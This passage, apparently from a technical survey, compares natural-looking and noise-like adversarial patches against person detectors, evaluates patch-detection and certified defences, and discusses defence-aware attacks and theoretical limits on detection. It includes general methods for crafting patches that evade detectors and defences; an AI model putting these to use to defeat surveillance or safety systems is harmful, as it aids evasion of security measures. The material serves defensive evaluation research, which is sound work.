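| YOLOv4 | 22.63% | 12.89% | 66.52% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 8.67% | 3.25% | 64.74% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 39.41% | 61.54% |

The unconstrained patch did more damage than the natural-looking one on all six detectors, by about 1 to 12 points. This held even on Faster R-CNN, where the natural-looking patch had the advantage of being optimised for the detector under test. The result counts against the idea that a natural appearance helps a patch transfer to other detectors. But the natural-looking patches did far more harm than plain grey ones, so looking natural weakened the attack only moderately.

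Later tests disagree about whether there is a price at all. These are the mAP figures for Faster R-CNN without any defence, from the strongest attack to the weakest:

| Tests by | Noise-like or printable patches | Natural-looking patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32.17%, 43.82%, 48.92% | 18.94%, 25.16%, 28.19% |
| Jing and colleagues | 49.99%, 50.37%, 67.40% | 47.66%, 60.70%, 62.80%, 72.23%, 73.52%, 74.30% |

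Wang and colleagues tested patches on five detectors. On four of them, every natural-looking patch beat every noise-like one, and on the fifth, YOLOv8, there was only one exception. But in tests by Jing and colleagues, five of the six natural-looking patches did less damage than two of the three printable ones.

Much of the second row can be explained by which detector each patch was optimised for. Jing and colleagues took their six natural-looking patches, labelled P1 to P6, from Hu and colleagues, who use the same labels for patches optimised for six different detectors. If the labels match, only P6 was optimised for Faster R-CNN, and P6 is the one that beat all three printable patches there, cutting mAP to 47.66%. On YOLOv3, P2, the patch optimised for that detector, likewise cut mAP to 42.36%, compared with 44.07% for the best printable patch.

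So the other five patches were at a disadvantage that had nothing to do with looking like dogs. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, patches optimised for other detectors left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 52.54% to 61.78%, and the weakest of them lowered it no more than a plain grey patch did. Jing and colleagues found that on YOLOv5s, which none of the six was optimised for, all six beat two of the three printable patches. The ranking therefore changes with the detector, even within one set of tests.

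A mismatch of this kind does not explain the results of Wang and colleagues as easily. They say that most of the patches in the studies they evaluated were trained on YOLO-type detectors, which should handicap both kinds of patch against Faster R-CNN. They measured 43.82% with the method of Thys and colleagues, close to the 39.41% that Hu and colleagues had found. But they measured 28.19% with Hu and colleagues' own method, which produces the natural-looking patch, while Hu and colleagues had got no lower than 42.47% on this detector. Most of the reversal therefore comes from the natural-looking patch doing better than before, which might be because its size, position or version was different.

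Size alone can produce differences this large. Jing and colleagues tested the same noise attack with 75-pixel and 100-pixel squares, the larger having about 1.8 times the area. Faster R-CNN's mAP was 52.52% with the smaller square and 3.84% with the larger, while YOLOv3's was 66.93% and 64.04%. A modest difference in size between a dog print and a noise-like patch could obscure the effect of their appearance on one detector and hardly matter on another.

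The number and position of the patches matter too. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares three arrangements of patches in aerial images, which cut mAP from 56.22% to 5.98%, 7.46% and 10.85%. Thys and colleagues had already found that their patch often failed when it was off-centre on the body. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most evaluations still assume a fixed position. To separate the effect of position from that of pattern, it pastes ten existing patches at every second pixel position and in three sizes across 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

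Even the same patch can give very different results in two laboratories. On YOLOv3 with the INRIA test images, Hu and colleagues report an mAP of 28.81% for P3, while Jing and colleagues report 64.93% for the patch with that label. If it is the same patch, the 36-point gap must come from its size and placement, the version of the detector or the method of scoring. That gap is several times the loss of effectiveness that Hu and colleagues found when they made patches look natural, so comparing a natural-looking patch in one paper with a noise-like patch in another is almost no help in judging how appearance affects an attack.

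The evidence from image classifiers has similar gaps. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) reports that TnT, another attack built on a pretrained GAN, succeeded up to three times as often as LaVAN on the same images, but the patches may have differed in size or position.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) comes closer to a controlled test, because it compares training with and without the terms that reward realism. Those terms made the patches more realistic while attack success stayed high, but success was already near its maximum for all but small patches. Against a ResNet classifier, patches of 8 × 8 pixels succeeded in 19.32% of cases, 32 × 32 pixels in 97.75%, and 64 × 64 pixels in almost all. At the larger sizes, a somewhat weaker pattern would still succeed nearly as often, so the comparison could miss a real loss of attack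 strength. A small patch would show that loss better, because it has few pixels with which to both fool the classifier and look realistic.

The results that vary only appearance, or come close to it, mostly suggest that natural-looking patches are moderately less effective at hiding people. *MVPatch* found this loss when it changed the weight given to appearance within one method, and Hu and colleagues found it on every detector they tried. The patches collected by Zheng and colleagues would allow a broader test. They come from two natural-looking attacks, one based on a GAN and one on a diffusion model, and six attacks without that constraint, each optimised separately for the same 11 detectors. Pasting natural-looking and unconstrained patches at the same size and position on the same people, with no defence running, would show how much effectiveness is lost by looking natural.

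## Do detectors still catch natural-looking patches and attacks designed against them?

A benchmark by Zheng and colleagues comes close to comparing attack strength directly, by pasting each patch onto every labelled person with no defence running. Noise-like patches cut the average precision (AP) for people from 92.70% on clean images to between 33.89% and 44.41%. Natural-looking patches cut it only to 73.48% when made by a GAN and 71.23% when made by a diffusion model, so they did between a third and a little under half as much damage. This gap is larger than the one Hu and colleagues found, and it contradicts tests by Wang and colleagues in which natural-looking patches were stronger. Natural-looking patches can still do more harm when a defence is running, if it misses them but removes the noise-like ones.

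### How many natural-looking patches do defences find?

The table shows localisation recall on natural-looking patches. Tarchoun et al. and Jing et al. used patches made with the GAN method of Hu and colleagues. Wang et al. tested patches from that method and from the diffusion method of Lin and colleagues, as well as LAP, the "legitimate" patch of Tan and colleagues, which resembles a flower.

| Tests by | Patch | A patch counts as found if | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
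|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarchoun and colleagues | GAN | IoU is above 0.5 | – | 38.80% | – | – |
| Jing and colleagues | GAN, six patches | the mask covers at least half of it | 0–29.69% | 27.30–35.68% | 31.16–81.49% | – |
| Wang and colleagues | GAN | IoU is above 0.5 | 9.57% | 8.45% | 48.24% | 71.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Diffusion | IoU is above 0.5 | 6.32% | 4.91% | 47.73% | 67.84% |
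| Wang and colleagues | LAP | IoU is above 0.5 | 1.42% | 5.68% | 39.98% | 62.33% |

Only the IoU criterion penalizes oversized masks. If a mask of 3,000 pixels completely covers a patch of 1,000 pixels, the coverage is 100% but the IoU is only 33%. Any single mask that passes the IoU test also passes the coverage test, so the coverage test is more lenient. Wang and colleagues also describe their figure as the share of predicted masks that reach the required overlap, which would make it precision. They treat it as recall everywhere else, so this is probably a wording error.

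PAD and APEX still detect many natural-looking patches, but APEX's image-level false positive rate was 11.45%, about twice its rate with noise-like patches.

A defence can give some protection even when its recall is low. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAC found only 1.42% of the LAP patches but raised Faster R-CNN's mAP from 18.94% to 48.89%. Jedi found 4.91% of the diffusion patches and raised mAP from 25.16% to 72.21%, slightly higher than with PAD, which found ten times as many. Partial masks may have disabled the patches, as they apparently did with Jedi and the corner squares. But in Jing and colleagues' tests on the same detector, SAC had near-zero recall and barely improved mAP. For one patch, mAP was 62.80% with and without SAC. Wang and colleagues' recall figures are therefore weak evidence that SAC and Jedi are useless against natural-looking patches.

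### Why SAC fails

SAC, the segmentation network trained on noise-like patches, labels each pixel as patch or not patch. It found every noise square that Jing and colleagues placed in the corner of an image, but its detection rate was at most 1.33% for five of the six natural-looking patches. The rate was 29.69% for the sixth, which may have kept more of the texture SAC had learned to recognise.

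SAC learned to recognise one family of attacks, so it doesn't detect a patch that looks like a picture of a dog. The same narrowness keeps it from doing harm on clean images, where Zheng and colleagues found that it left the AP of all 11 object detectors unchanged to two decimal places. An operator who tested SAC only on clean footage and noise-like patches would find it almost perfect.

### Why reports of Jedi disagree

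Tarchoun and colleagues say in their abstract that their method, Jedi, detects 90% of patches on average. Their three localisation results for noise-like patches average 90.47%, but including the 38.80% for natural-looking patches lowers the average to 77.55%.

The patches' natural look may not have caused the drop. Tarchoun and colleagues measured localisation of noise-like patches on ImageNet, Pascal VOC and the indoor CASIA footage, but used the outdoor INRIA photographs for the natural-looking ones, so both the patch and the background changed. Jedi had also performed much worse against noise-like patches on INRIA than on CASIA.

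On INRIA photographs, Jing and colleagues found that Jedi's recall was similar for printable patches (28.89% to 34.63%) and natural-looking ones (27.30% to 35.68%). This suggests that the photographs were the main reason for the low recall. In tests by Wang and colleagues, however, recall was 37.99% to 48.18% for noise-like patches and less than 9% for natural-looking ones, which suggests that the type of patch mattered more.

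Jedi's results also depend on its settings. Jing and colleagues found that the defaults worked less well and tuned them for some patches. Zheng and colleagues kept the original settings and weights, and Jedi came seventh of the nine defences by average AP. It is fair to object that testing Jedi on new scenes without updating its clean-image statistics puts it at a disadvantage, but an operator faces the same difficulty.

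The scoring criterion explains less of the difference between the two results, because Jing and colleagues used the more lenient criterion and still found fewer natural-looking patches with Jedi than Tarchoun and colleagues had.

LGS, the older defence that looks for steep pixel changes, located 73.11% of the natural-looking patches in Tarchoun and colleagues' test, almost twice as many as Jedi. Many of these patches evidently still contain abrupt pixel changes, even though they may look like dogs to a person. But Jedi protected the object detector much better than LGS did.

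### Normal, or only unfamiliar?

A defence could miss a natural-looking patch because the patch resembles ordinary image content, or because it differs from the patches the defence learned to recognise. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between natural-looking and noise-like patches, and favour the second explanation.

Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images. A pretrained network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean and spread of those features in the two sets. For a single feature, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it would be

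FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

For patches optimised against Faster R-CNN, three noise-like attacks were at distances of 57 to 75 from one another. The two natural-looking attacks were 138 apart and 149 to 173 from the noise-like attacks. Training a defence on noise-like patches would therefore expose it to little that resembles the natural-looking ones.

Surprisingly, natural-looking patches were no closer to clean images than noise-like ones, according to the distances in Zheng and colleagues' supplement. The noise-like patches were 91 to 127 away from clean images, and the natural-looking ones 156 and 159. For patches optimised against another detector, DDETR, the distances were 94 to 111 for noise-like patches and 108 to 112 for natural-looking ones. If natural-looking patches really are this far from normal content, a defence with a good model of normal images could still find them.

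However, FID may exaggerate how much the patches differ from clean images. Each attack contributes one pattern per object detector, so a set built from that pattern varies little. Clean images vary much more, so the second term of the formula would be large even if the pattern were a flawless photograph of a dog.

The defences' results give a second way to compare the explanations. Zheng and colleagues say that most defences help only slightly against natural-looking patches, but these patches also did less damage, so there was less to repair. The table therefore shows the AP each defence regained as a share of the AP lost to the patch, measured from the clean average of 92.70%.

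| Defence | Noise-like patches | GAN patch | Diffusion patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 22–31% | 0% | 1% |
| Adversarial YOLO | 35–41% | 10% | 4% |
| NAPGuard | 49–76% | 40% | 13% |
| DIFFender | 20–32% | −31% | 4% |
| NutNet | 56–74% | 37% | 47% |
| PAD | 59–66% | 50% | 62% |

These shares are approximate because the clean and attacked averages may not cover exactly the same images. The DIFFender figures come from a reconstruction because its published code was incomplete.

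The first three defences learned from examples of patches, and all of them do worse on the natural-looking ones. PAD, which learned from no patches, does only slightly worse. NutNet learned only what clean images look like. It splits the picture into blocks and rebuilds them with an autoencoder trained to be bad at rebuilding anything but clean images, then treats poorly rebuilt blocks as part of a patch. Its performance drops more than PAD's, but it still undoes over a third of the damage. DIFFender also relies on a model of ordinary images and does badly, so having such a model is not enough.

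NutNet detects a wider range of patches, but it lowered average AP on clean images from 92.70% to 89.41% because it sometimes misclassified the background as a patch.

PAD's good result may depend on the patches being pasted in digitally. In Jing and colleagues' tests of three natural-looking patches on YOLOv8n, PAD's recompression map alone gave an mAP of 76.1%, 85.4% and 82.2%, while using both of PAD's maps gave 78.7%, 85.4% and 81.5%. Recompression thus accounted for nearly all of PAD's performance, and it is less useful for printed patches. Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them at different distances, angles and light levels. Several defences that PAD had beaten on digital images did better than PAD on these photographs, because PAD tended to mistake people for patches.

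### Training on more kinds of patch

Wu, Wang and colleagues designed NAPGuard (2024), an object detector that draws boxes around patches, to catch natural-looking ones. It is trained to align the features that make different patches harmful, and on new images it suppresses features associated with a natural appearance. This is sensible because a patch that looks like a dog and one that looks like noise have to exploit the same weaknesses in the model under attack.

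NAPGuard was trained on GAP, a collection with 25 types of patch. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, it still outlined natural-looking patches much less accurately than noise-like ones. With pixels pooled over all images, its masks reached an overlap of 77.18% for the noise-like T-SEA patch, but only 10.59% for the GAN patch and 35.01% for the diffusion patch.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on their own collection of 94 types. These are the AP values for people before and after:

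| Patch | SAC | Adversarial YOLO | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 70.03% → 76.86% | 72.94% → 78.52% | 78.96% → 85.42% |
| Diffusion | 68.50% → 76.48% | 69.26% → 76.83% | 71.37% → 85.71% |
| AdvCloak (not in the training data) | 4.17% → 71.29% | 18.29% → 22.36% | 52.21% → 73.16% |
| AdvTshirt (not in the training data) | 34.27% → 64.47% | 8.19% → 37.53% | 50.21% → 70.89% |

The reported average improvement of 15.09 points covers these four attacks and three others. For the two natural-looking attacks alone, it is 8.1 points. A single result, SAC on AdvCloak, contributes 67 points.

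The gains on natural-looking patches also come from an easy test. The researchers pasted each patch into 1,000 images and used 60% of the collection for training, so the retrained defences were probably tested on the same dog patches they were trained on, just in different photographs. The two unseen attacks test generalisation better, but both produce noise-like patches. Nobody has yet used this collection to show that training on some natural-looking patches helps a defence detect different ones.

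More training data can make a detector worse. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on the printed patches in APRICOT, its AP fell from 52.21% to 43.85% on AdvCloak and from 50.21% to 41.27% on AdvTshirt.

They also attribute some of NAPGuard's failures to patch shape, because the detector can draw only rectangular boxes, but their results give this little support. AP was 78.54% with a square patch, 75.49% with a round one, 74.09% with a dog-shaped one and 77.36% with a cartoon pattern. It was only 52.21% with AdvCloak, which is rectangular, so an unfamiliar pattern seems to matter more than the patch's outline.

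Appearing attacks pose a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues pasted a patch that imitates a person into photographs without people. *Adversarial YOLO*, which recognises people and patches with the same network, often reported the patch as a person and gave no protection. PAD and NutNet removed all the false detections of people on all six object detectors tested, though the test used only one patch.

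*The Unseen Adversaries* more directly measures the gap between detecting familiar and unfamiliar patches. The experiment used ten patches, pasted into photographs from ImageNet and COCO. A pretrained network extracted features from each image, and a simple classifier used them to decide whether the image contained a patch, without locating it. Each classifier learned from clean images and images containing just one of the ten patches.

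On new images with the same patch, the best combination was 99.30% accurate on COCO and 99.00% on ImageNet. On images with the other nine patches, a different combination did best, averaging 79.90% on COCO and 76.90% on ImageNet. The classifiers that had done best on familiar patches lost the most accuracy. The paper warns that near-perfect scores on known patches can give "a false sense of security".

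Accuracy also depended on which patch the classifier was trained on. With features from VGG16, a convolutional network, average accuracy on unseen COCO patches ranged from 59% to 80%. With a vision transformer, which relates all parts of the image to one another, it ranged from 73% to 86%. Adding random noise to the test images lowered the transformer version's accuracy by another five or six points.

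A defender could probably do better than these figures, since a real system would learn from more than one patch. The figures may also make detection look more practical than it is, because accuracy combines missed patches and false alarms. If the error rate at 80% accuracy were the same for patched and clean images, one clean image in five would raise an alarm. The paper also doesn't describe its patches as natural-looking, so disguised ones could be harder to detect.

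### Attacks that know the defence

A natural-looking patch may escape a defence without its maker knowing that the defence exists. A defence-aware attack aims at the defence directly. In general terms, it searches for the patch with the lowest value of

total = S + λ × D

S is again the object detector's score for the person, but the penalty D now measures how strongly the defence marks the patch. If D is a smooth function of the pixels, the attacker can work out how each pixel affects it and lower S and D together. Saha and colleagues fooled their own patch-recognising network this way.

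Researchers learned from work on faint perturbations spread over whole images to insist on testing detectors against attacks designed to evade them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the published detection methods they examined, using attacks that took the detector into account. They concluded that several properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial images were not.

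Later papers tested their defences against attacks designed to beat them, but these tests were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, although most of the designers had tried to run such tests. A designer who sees a few attacks fail still knows little about what a more persistent attacker could do.

### Limiting a patch's entropy

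Tarchoun and colleagues attacked Jedi by limiting the patch's entropy. Their search alternated between strengthening the patch and merging some of its colours until its entropy fell below a set limit. On Pascal VOC, the resulting patches partly evaded Jedi, but their success rate against an undefended classifier fell from 64% to 8%.

The attacker cares about how often the attack succeeds with the defence running. As an invented example, suppose Jedi repairs 80% of successful ordinary attacks but only 20% of successful low-entropy ones. The ordinary patch, which succeeds 64% of the time without Jedi, then succeeds in 64% × 0.2 = 12.8% of cases. The low-entropy patch, which succeeds 8% of the time without Jedi, succeeds in 8% × 0.8 = 6.4%, so the attacker would do worse by using it to evade Jedi. An intermediate entropy limit might work better than either, so the limits in between matter too.

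The experiment only modestly supports Tarchoun and colleagues' conjecture that effective patches need high entropy. Merging colours in a nearly finished pattern is a crude way to search for low-entropy patterns, and searching for them from the start might yield stronger ones.

The choice of task could matter even more. Tarchoun and colleagues also tried natural-looking patches on classifiers, and these succeeded in no more than 8% of cases. Yet natural-looking patches do hide people from object detectors, so the low-entropy patches might also work well on tasks other than classification.

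Infrared attacks are a possible counterexample to the general claim that effective patches need high entropy. Wang and colleagues tested a patch modelled on a QR code, which cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on thermal images to 19.91%. If the patch has only two tones, as its name suggests, its histogram entropy is at most 1 bit. Jedi located 19.28% of these patches. Thermal images differ from colour photographs in many ways, so this does not prove that low-entropy patches can also be effective in colour.

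### Can an attack only weaken the anomaly?

Wang and colleagues tested APEX against three modified versions of the attack by Thys and colleagues. One interferes with the boxes that guide APEX's search, another is designed to make the patch statistically more like its background, and the third disturbs the heat map of boundaries. The patches showed up less in the heat maps, but APEX still located them. With APEX running, AP was slightly lower under the modified attacks than under the original.

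Wang and colleagues say that such objectives "can at most attenuate the statistical anomalies", not remove them entirely. Even if this is true, APEX could still miss the patch, because it marks only the top 15% of values in each crop. For example, if the cut-off is 0.6 and ordinary clothing scores around 0.3, an attack that lowers the patch's score from 0.9 to 0.55 would leave it clearly unusual, but APEX would no longer mark it.

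The tests also give little indication of how effective an attacker's patches could become. The modified attacks took longer to converge than the original, but the researchers ran all four for the same number of rounds, so some may have stopped before reaching full strength. Wang and colleagues note that more computation could produce more effective patches. At the speeds they report, the slowest attack took about seven hours and the original two and a half, which would do little to deter an attacker.

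One of the attacks may have been counterproductive. If it tried to blend the patch in by raising the patch's mutual information with the background, it would have made the patch more conspicuous under APEX's published formula. Overall, the attacks did make the patches less visible in the heat maps, but an attacker who worked from the software itself might do considerably better.

### When a defence is only hard to optimise against

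Zheng and colleagues ran defence-aware attacks on a wider range of defences. SAC was easy to bypass. Patches with smoother patterns defeated LGS, and most attackers already smooth their patches so that they print well. The attacks had little effect on PAD. DIFFender resisted them better than NutNet did. Attacks on Jedi were much weaker when they suppressed the property Jedi detects.

According to Zheng and colleagues, the attacks on five defences, including Jedi, SAC and DIFFender, came from those defences' own papers. The benchmark repeated the designers' tests under common conditions, which makes the scores easier to compare. But any weakness in the attacks carries over, so the result for Jedi is not independent confirmation.

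Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance partly to its segmentation model, SAM, which makes it hard to trace how a change to the patch affects the final mask. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to the randomness of its diffusion model. Both make it harder to optimise a patch by the usual method, but an evasive patch may still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that attackers can often get around such obstacles by replacing an untraceable step with a similar traceable one, or by averaging over the randomness.

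An attacker may not need to account for SAM to evade PAD, because SAM only refines what the heat maps have marked. Zheng and colleagues targeted the properties behind the heat maps by optimizing the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and quality. That was a reasonable choice, but the attack may have failed because matching those properties was a poor substitute for attacking the heat maps directly.

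A more convincing test would attack the heat maps as the software computes them, continue until the attack stops improving, and try several values of λ. It would measure success by whether the protected object detector still finds the person. Ideally, the attackers would also have no stake in the defence.

Tests should also let attackers combine methods. Tarchoun and colleagues tested natural-looking patches and low-entropy patches separately, and Wang and colleagues built all three of their modified attacks on a noise-like patch. A real attacker could start with a picture of a dog, which already escapes detection more often, and then optimise it against the defence.

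## Is there a limit in principle, and what can be done without defining normal?

If an attacker combined these methods so well that every pattern were as common among the patches as among harmless prints, a detector that uses only the image could do no better than chance. Any rule that flagged 30% of the patches would also flag 30% of the harmless prints.

### A ceiling on detection

Real patches differ from ordinary content to some degree, and the total variation distance measures how much. It is the largest difference, over all possible collections of images, between the probability that a patched image belongs to the collection and the probability that a clean image does. The distance is 0 if patched and clean images follow the same distribution, and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap.

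The images that a detector flags are one such collection. The share of patched images in it is the true positive rate, and the share of clean images in it is the false positive rate. Their difference cannot exceed the largest possible difference, so

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + total variation distance

If the distance is 0.05, a detector that flags 1% of clean images can catch at most 6% of patched ones. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate requires a distance of at least 0.89.

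Even the best possible detector may fall far below this ceiling. Suppose 10% of ordinary shirts have dog prints, and every attacker wears a dog print that nobody can tell from the others. The distance is 0.9, and a detector that flags every dog print catches all the attackers with a false positive rate of 10%, which meets the bound. But at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can flag only one dog print in ten, so it catches 10% of the attackers, while the bound is 91%.

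The bound also applies to anything that software computes from the image, including entropy, heat maps and the protected model's internal responses. These summaries can only preserve or reduce the distance. If an attacker's patches have the same distribution of entropy as shirt prints, an entropy threshold flags both equally often, even if the patterns look nothing alike. Matching one statistic is much easier than matching whole images, so a defence that relies on one statistic can fail even when the full image contains enough information to tell patches from prints. Evidence from outside the image, such as a thermal camera, could increase the distance.

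### Effective patterns and normal patterns

The bound leaves open whether a patch can be both effective and normal. Some patterns that fit on a shirt are effective, meaning they hide the wearer from a given object detector, and some are normal, meaning people actually wear them. A patch that nobody can distinguish from clothing has to be both.

The more often patches hide people compared with ordinary prints, the less closely they can match the distribution of those prints. Suppose patches hide people from an object detector 90% of the time and ordinary prints do so 1% of the time. The distance between the two distributions of images is at least the difference between these rates, 0.89. For the distance to fall to 0.05, ordinary prints would have to hide their wearers at least 85% of the time, and nobody would use a detector that poor. Strong patches therefore cannot closely match the distribution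 of clothes that a working detector handles well. Weak patches might, because if they hide people only 6% of the time, this argument guarantees a distance of only 0.05.

In principle, a patch detector could flag every image in which the person-detection system misses someone. Its only false alarms would come from ordinary prints that hide their wearers, and even those alarms would be useful. But to do this, the patch detector would have to find the missed person itself, and it could then simply report the person without looking for a patch.

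Even a small overlap between ordinary shirt prints and patterns that hide people from an object detector could help an attacker, who needs only one pattern and can wear it every day. To measure the overlap, researchers could paste thousands of photographed shirt prints onto the same people, at the same size and position, and count how often the detector misses the person. They could also search those prints for the most effective one and test it in new scenes. The overlap would probably be small if the best of 100,000 real prints hardly affected the detector, and large if a short search turned up strong prints.

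Experiments with harmless content suggest that patterns chosen without optimisation seldom work well as attacks. Random-noise and plain grey patches, for example, did far less damage than optimised ones. Patches made to look natural give a rough idea of what a search can achieve. They still hide some people from object detectors, though usually fewer than noise-like patches do. However, a generated picture of a dog is not an existing commercial print, and its fine detail may be far from normal. Attacks that use real stickers and choose only their position and angle are better evidence that some normal content can also be adversarial, at least for the models they fool.

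### Is detecting an attack easier than resisting it?

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting an attack on an image is closely related to recognising the object correctly despite the attack, although detection seems easier. The proof applies when the size of an attack can be measured as a distance between images.

The proof starts with a detector that labels a clean image x correctly. For every image within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From this, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2. It works in two steps:

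1. Run the detector on the attacked image x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds, because the clean image x is within ε/2 of x̂. Any accepted image it finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. Within that distance, the detector never gives a wrong label. A detector that is robust to changes of size 8 therefore yields a classifier that is robust to changes of size 4. The same factor of two occurs in error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

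A similar construction turns a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 into a detector for changes of ε, but the detector's accuracy on clean images may fall to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

The proof ignores how much computation the construction needs. For a neural network, the search in the second step is intractable, so the construction is not a practical classifier. Tramèr uses it to check whether published claims are plausible. The construction needs no extra training data, and some evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. An extremely good detector would therefore imply a surprising advance in classification.

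The results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. For example, one detector's CIFAR-10 results implied 75% accuracy at a distance where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the researchers had not tested their detectors against defence-aware attacks.

These detectors dealt with small changes spread over the image, and the proof does not carry over directly to patches. It relies on the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from x to a third image is never more than the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to that image. Patch size, measured as a number of adjacent pixels, doesn't obey this rule. If one small sticker in the left corner turns x into x̂, and another in the right corner turns x̂ into a third image, then x and the third image differ in two separate places, which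 no single small patch could cover.

One can adapt the argument by counting patches, which Tramèr does not do. Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels every image with up to two patches of a given size. If the detector rejects an image with one patch, the classifier tries every possible change to one patch-sized region until the detector accepts the result. The clean image is among these candidates, and every candidate differs from it by at most two patches, so the accepted label is correct. Reliable detection of two patches therefore implies resistance to one, though the search would take an absurd amount of computation. The results for Jedi and PAD are not this strong, since they concern particular attacks.

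### Assuming a size instead of an appearance

Certified defences do not need a definition of normal. They assume that the attacker controls a limited number of regions, usually one, of limited size, and they allow any content there. For some images, they can prove that no such patch changes the result. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images that have this guarantee with the correct label. It is a lower bound on accuracy under any such attack, including defence-aware attacks, whether the patch looks natural or like noise.

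*PatchGuard* (2020) limits how many of an image classifier's features a patch can affect. Each feature depends on a part of the image called its receptive field. In many networks these fields are large, so one patch can influence nearly every feature. PatchGuard uses small fields, then masks the features that the patch seems to have corrupted.

For example, if each feature covers 9 neighbouring pixels in a row of 100, there are 92 possible features, and a patch 5 pixels wide can overlap at most 13 of them. If each feature covers 61 pixels, there are only 40 possible features, and the same patch placed near the middle overlaps them all.

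Small receptive fields also prevent each feature from capturing an object's overall shape. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) report that the best earlier certified defences, including PatchGuard, were about 55% accurate on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 80% to 90% for leading undefended classifiers.

### Two rounds of masking on a small grid

PatchCleanser works with any image classifier because it changes only the image. It covers parts of the image with masks and compares the classifier's predictions. The masks must be large enough, and close enough together, for at least one to cover the whole patch wherever it is.

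In an image of 6 × 6 pixels, a 2 × 2 patch always fits under at least one of nine 3 × 3 masks. The masks cover columns 1–3, 3–5 or 4–6, and the same choices of rows. A patch that starts in column 1 or 2 fits under the first group of columns, one that starts in column 3 or 4 under the second, and one that starts in column 5 under the third. A mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the step between masks minus 1, which here is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

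Suppose the image shows a stop sign. To certify it, the defender applies each of the nine masks alone and each of the 36 pairs to the clean image. If the classifier outputs "stop" all 45 times, the guarantee holds.

Now an attacker puts a patch in the middle, on rows and columns 3 and 4. Only the central mask covers all of it. With that mask in place, the image is identical to one the defender has already checked, so the answer is "stop". In the worst case, the attacker controls the answers under the other eight masks.

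If all nine answers agree, they must be "stop", and PatchCleanser returns that label. If the attacker makes the other eight "speed limit", then "stop" is in the minority. For each minority answer, PatchCleanser keeps the mask that produced it and adds each of the nine masks in turn. The central mask still hides the patch, so all nine new answers are "stop", and PatchCleanser accepts that label.

The attacker could also produce a third answer, such as "yield", under one of the other masks. In the second round, PatchCleanser adds the central mask to that one too, which hides the patch and brings back "stop". The answers disagree, so PatchCleanser discards "yield". If no minority answer survives, it returns the majority answer, which must be "stop" because a correct minority answer would have survived. PatchCleanser therefore returns "stop" whatever the patch looks like, and the same reasoning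 works for any other patch position.

The guarantee depends on the classifier recognising the sign under every pair of masks. For a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet photograph and a 32 × 32 pixel patch, about 2% of the area, the standard setting uses 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels, and two of them can hide 16% of the image.

Traffic sign classifiers can fall far short of this requirement. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained classifiers, assuming a patch covering 2.4% of the image. It certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. For the smaller classifier, a mask at the border caused errors in about 3% of cases, but a mask over the centre caused them in 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike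 once a mask hides the digits.

The researchers then trained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the same masks, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. On clean images, the defended versions were 93.2% and 93.7% accurate, compared with 97.9% and 99.2% for the normally trained, undefended classifiers. On images with actual patches optimised against the undefended classifiers, PatchCleanser without this mask training slightly reduced accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the larger classifier. With the training, accuracy was 85.7%. The study is small, with 2,000 test images and one training run per setting, and it used digital patches.

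### How many images have a guarantee?

These results are for ImageNet with one square patch covering about 2% of the image. An undefended vision transformer of the type used with PatchCleanser is 84.8% accurate on clean images.

| Defence | Results from | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard | Xiang and colleagues | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | Xiang and colleagues | 83.9% | 62.1% |
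| PatchCURE | Zhou and colleagues | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | Zhou and colleagues | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask | Lyu and colleagues | 84.5% | 75.5% (claimed) |

*PatchCURE* (2023) is a more efficient defence related to PatchCleanser that can also apply the masks to features inside the network. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured PatchCURE alongside its own defence. PatchCleanser loses only about one point of accuracy on clean images, but it gives no guarantee for more than a third of the test images. Those images are not necessarily vulnerable, since an attacker would still have to find a patch that works.

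The highest figure in the table, from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), is doubtful. CertMask uses a single round of masking in which at least six masks cover each possible patch. If the classifier's answers differ across the masked images, CertMask returns a label that occurs exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The paper proves that the masks cover the patch, but not that this vote gives the right label.

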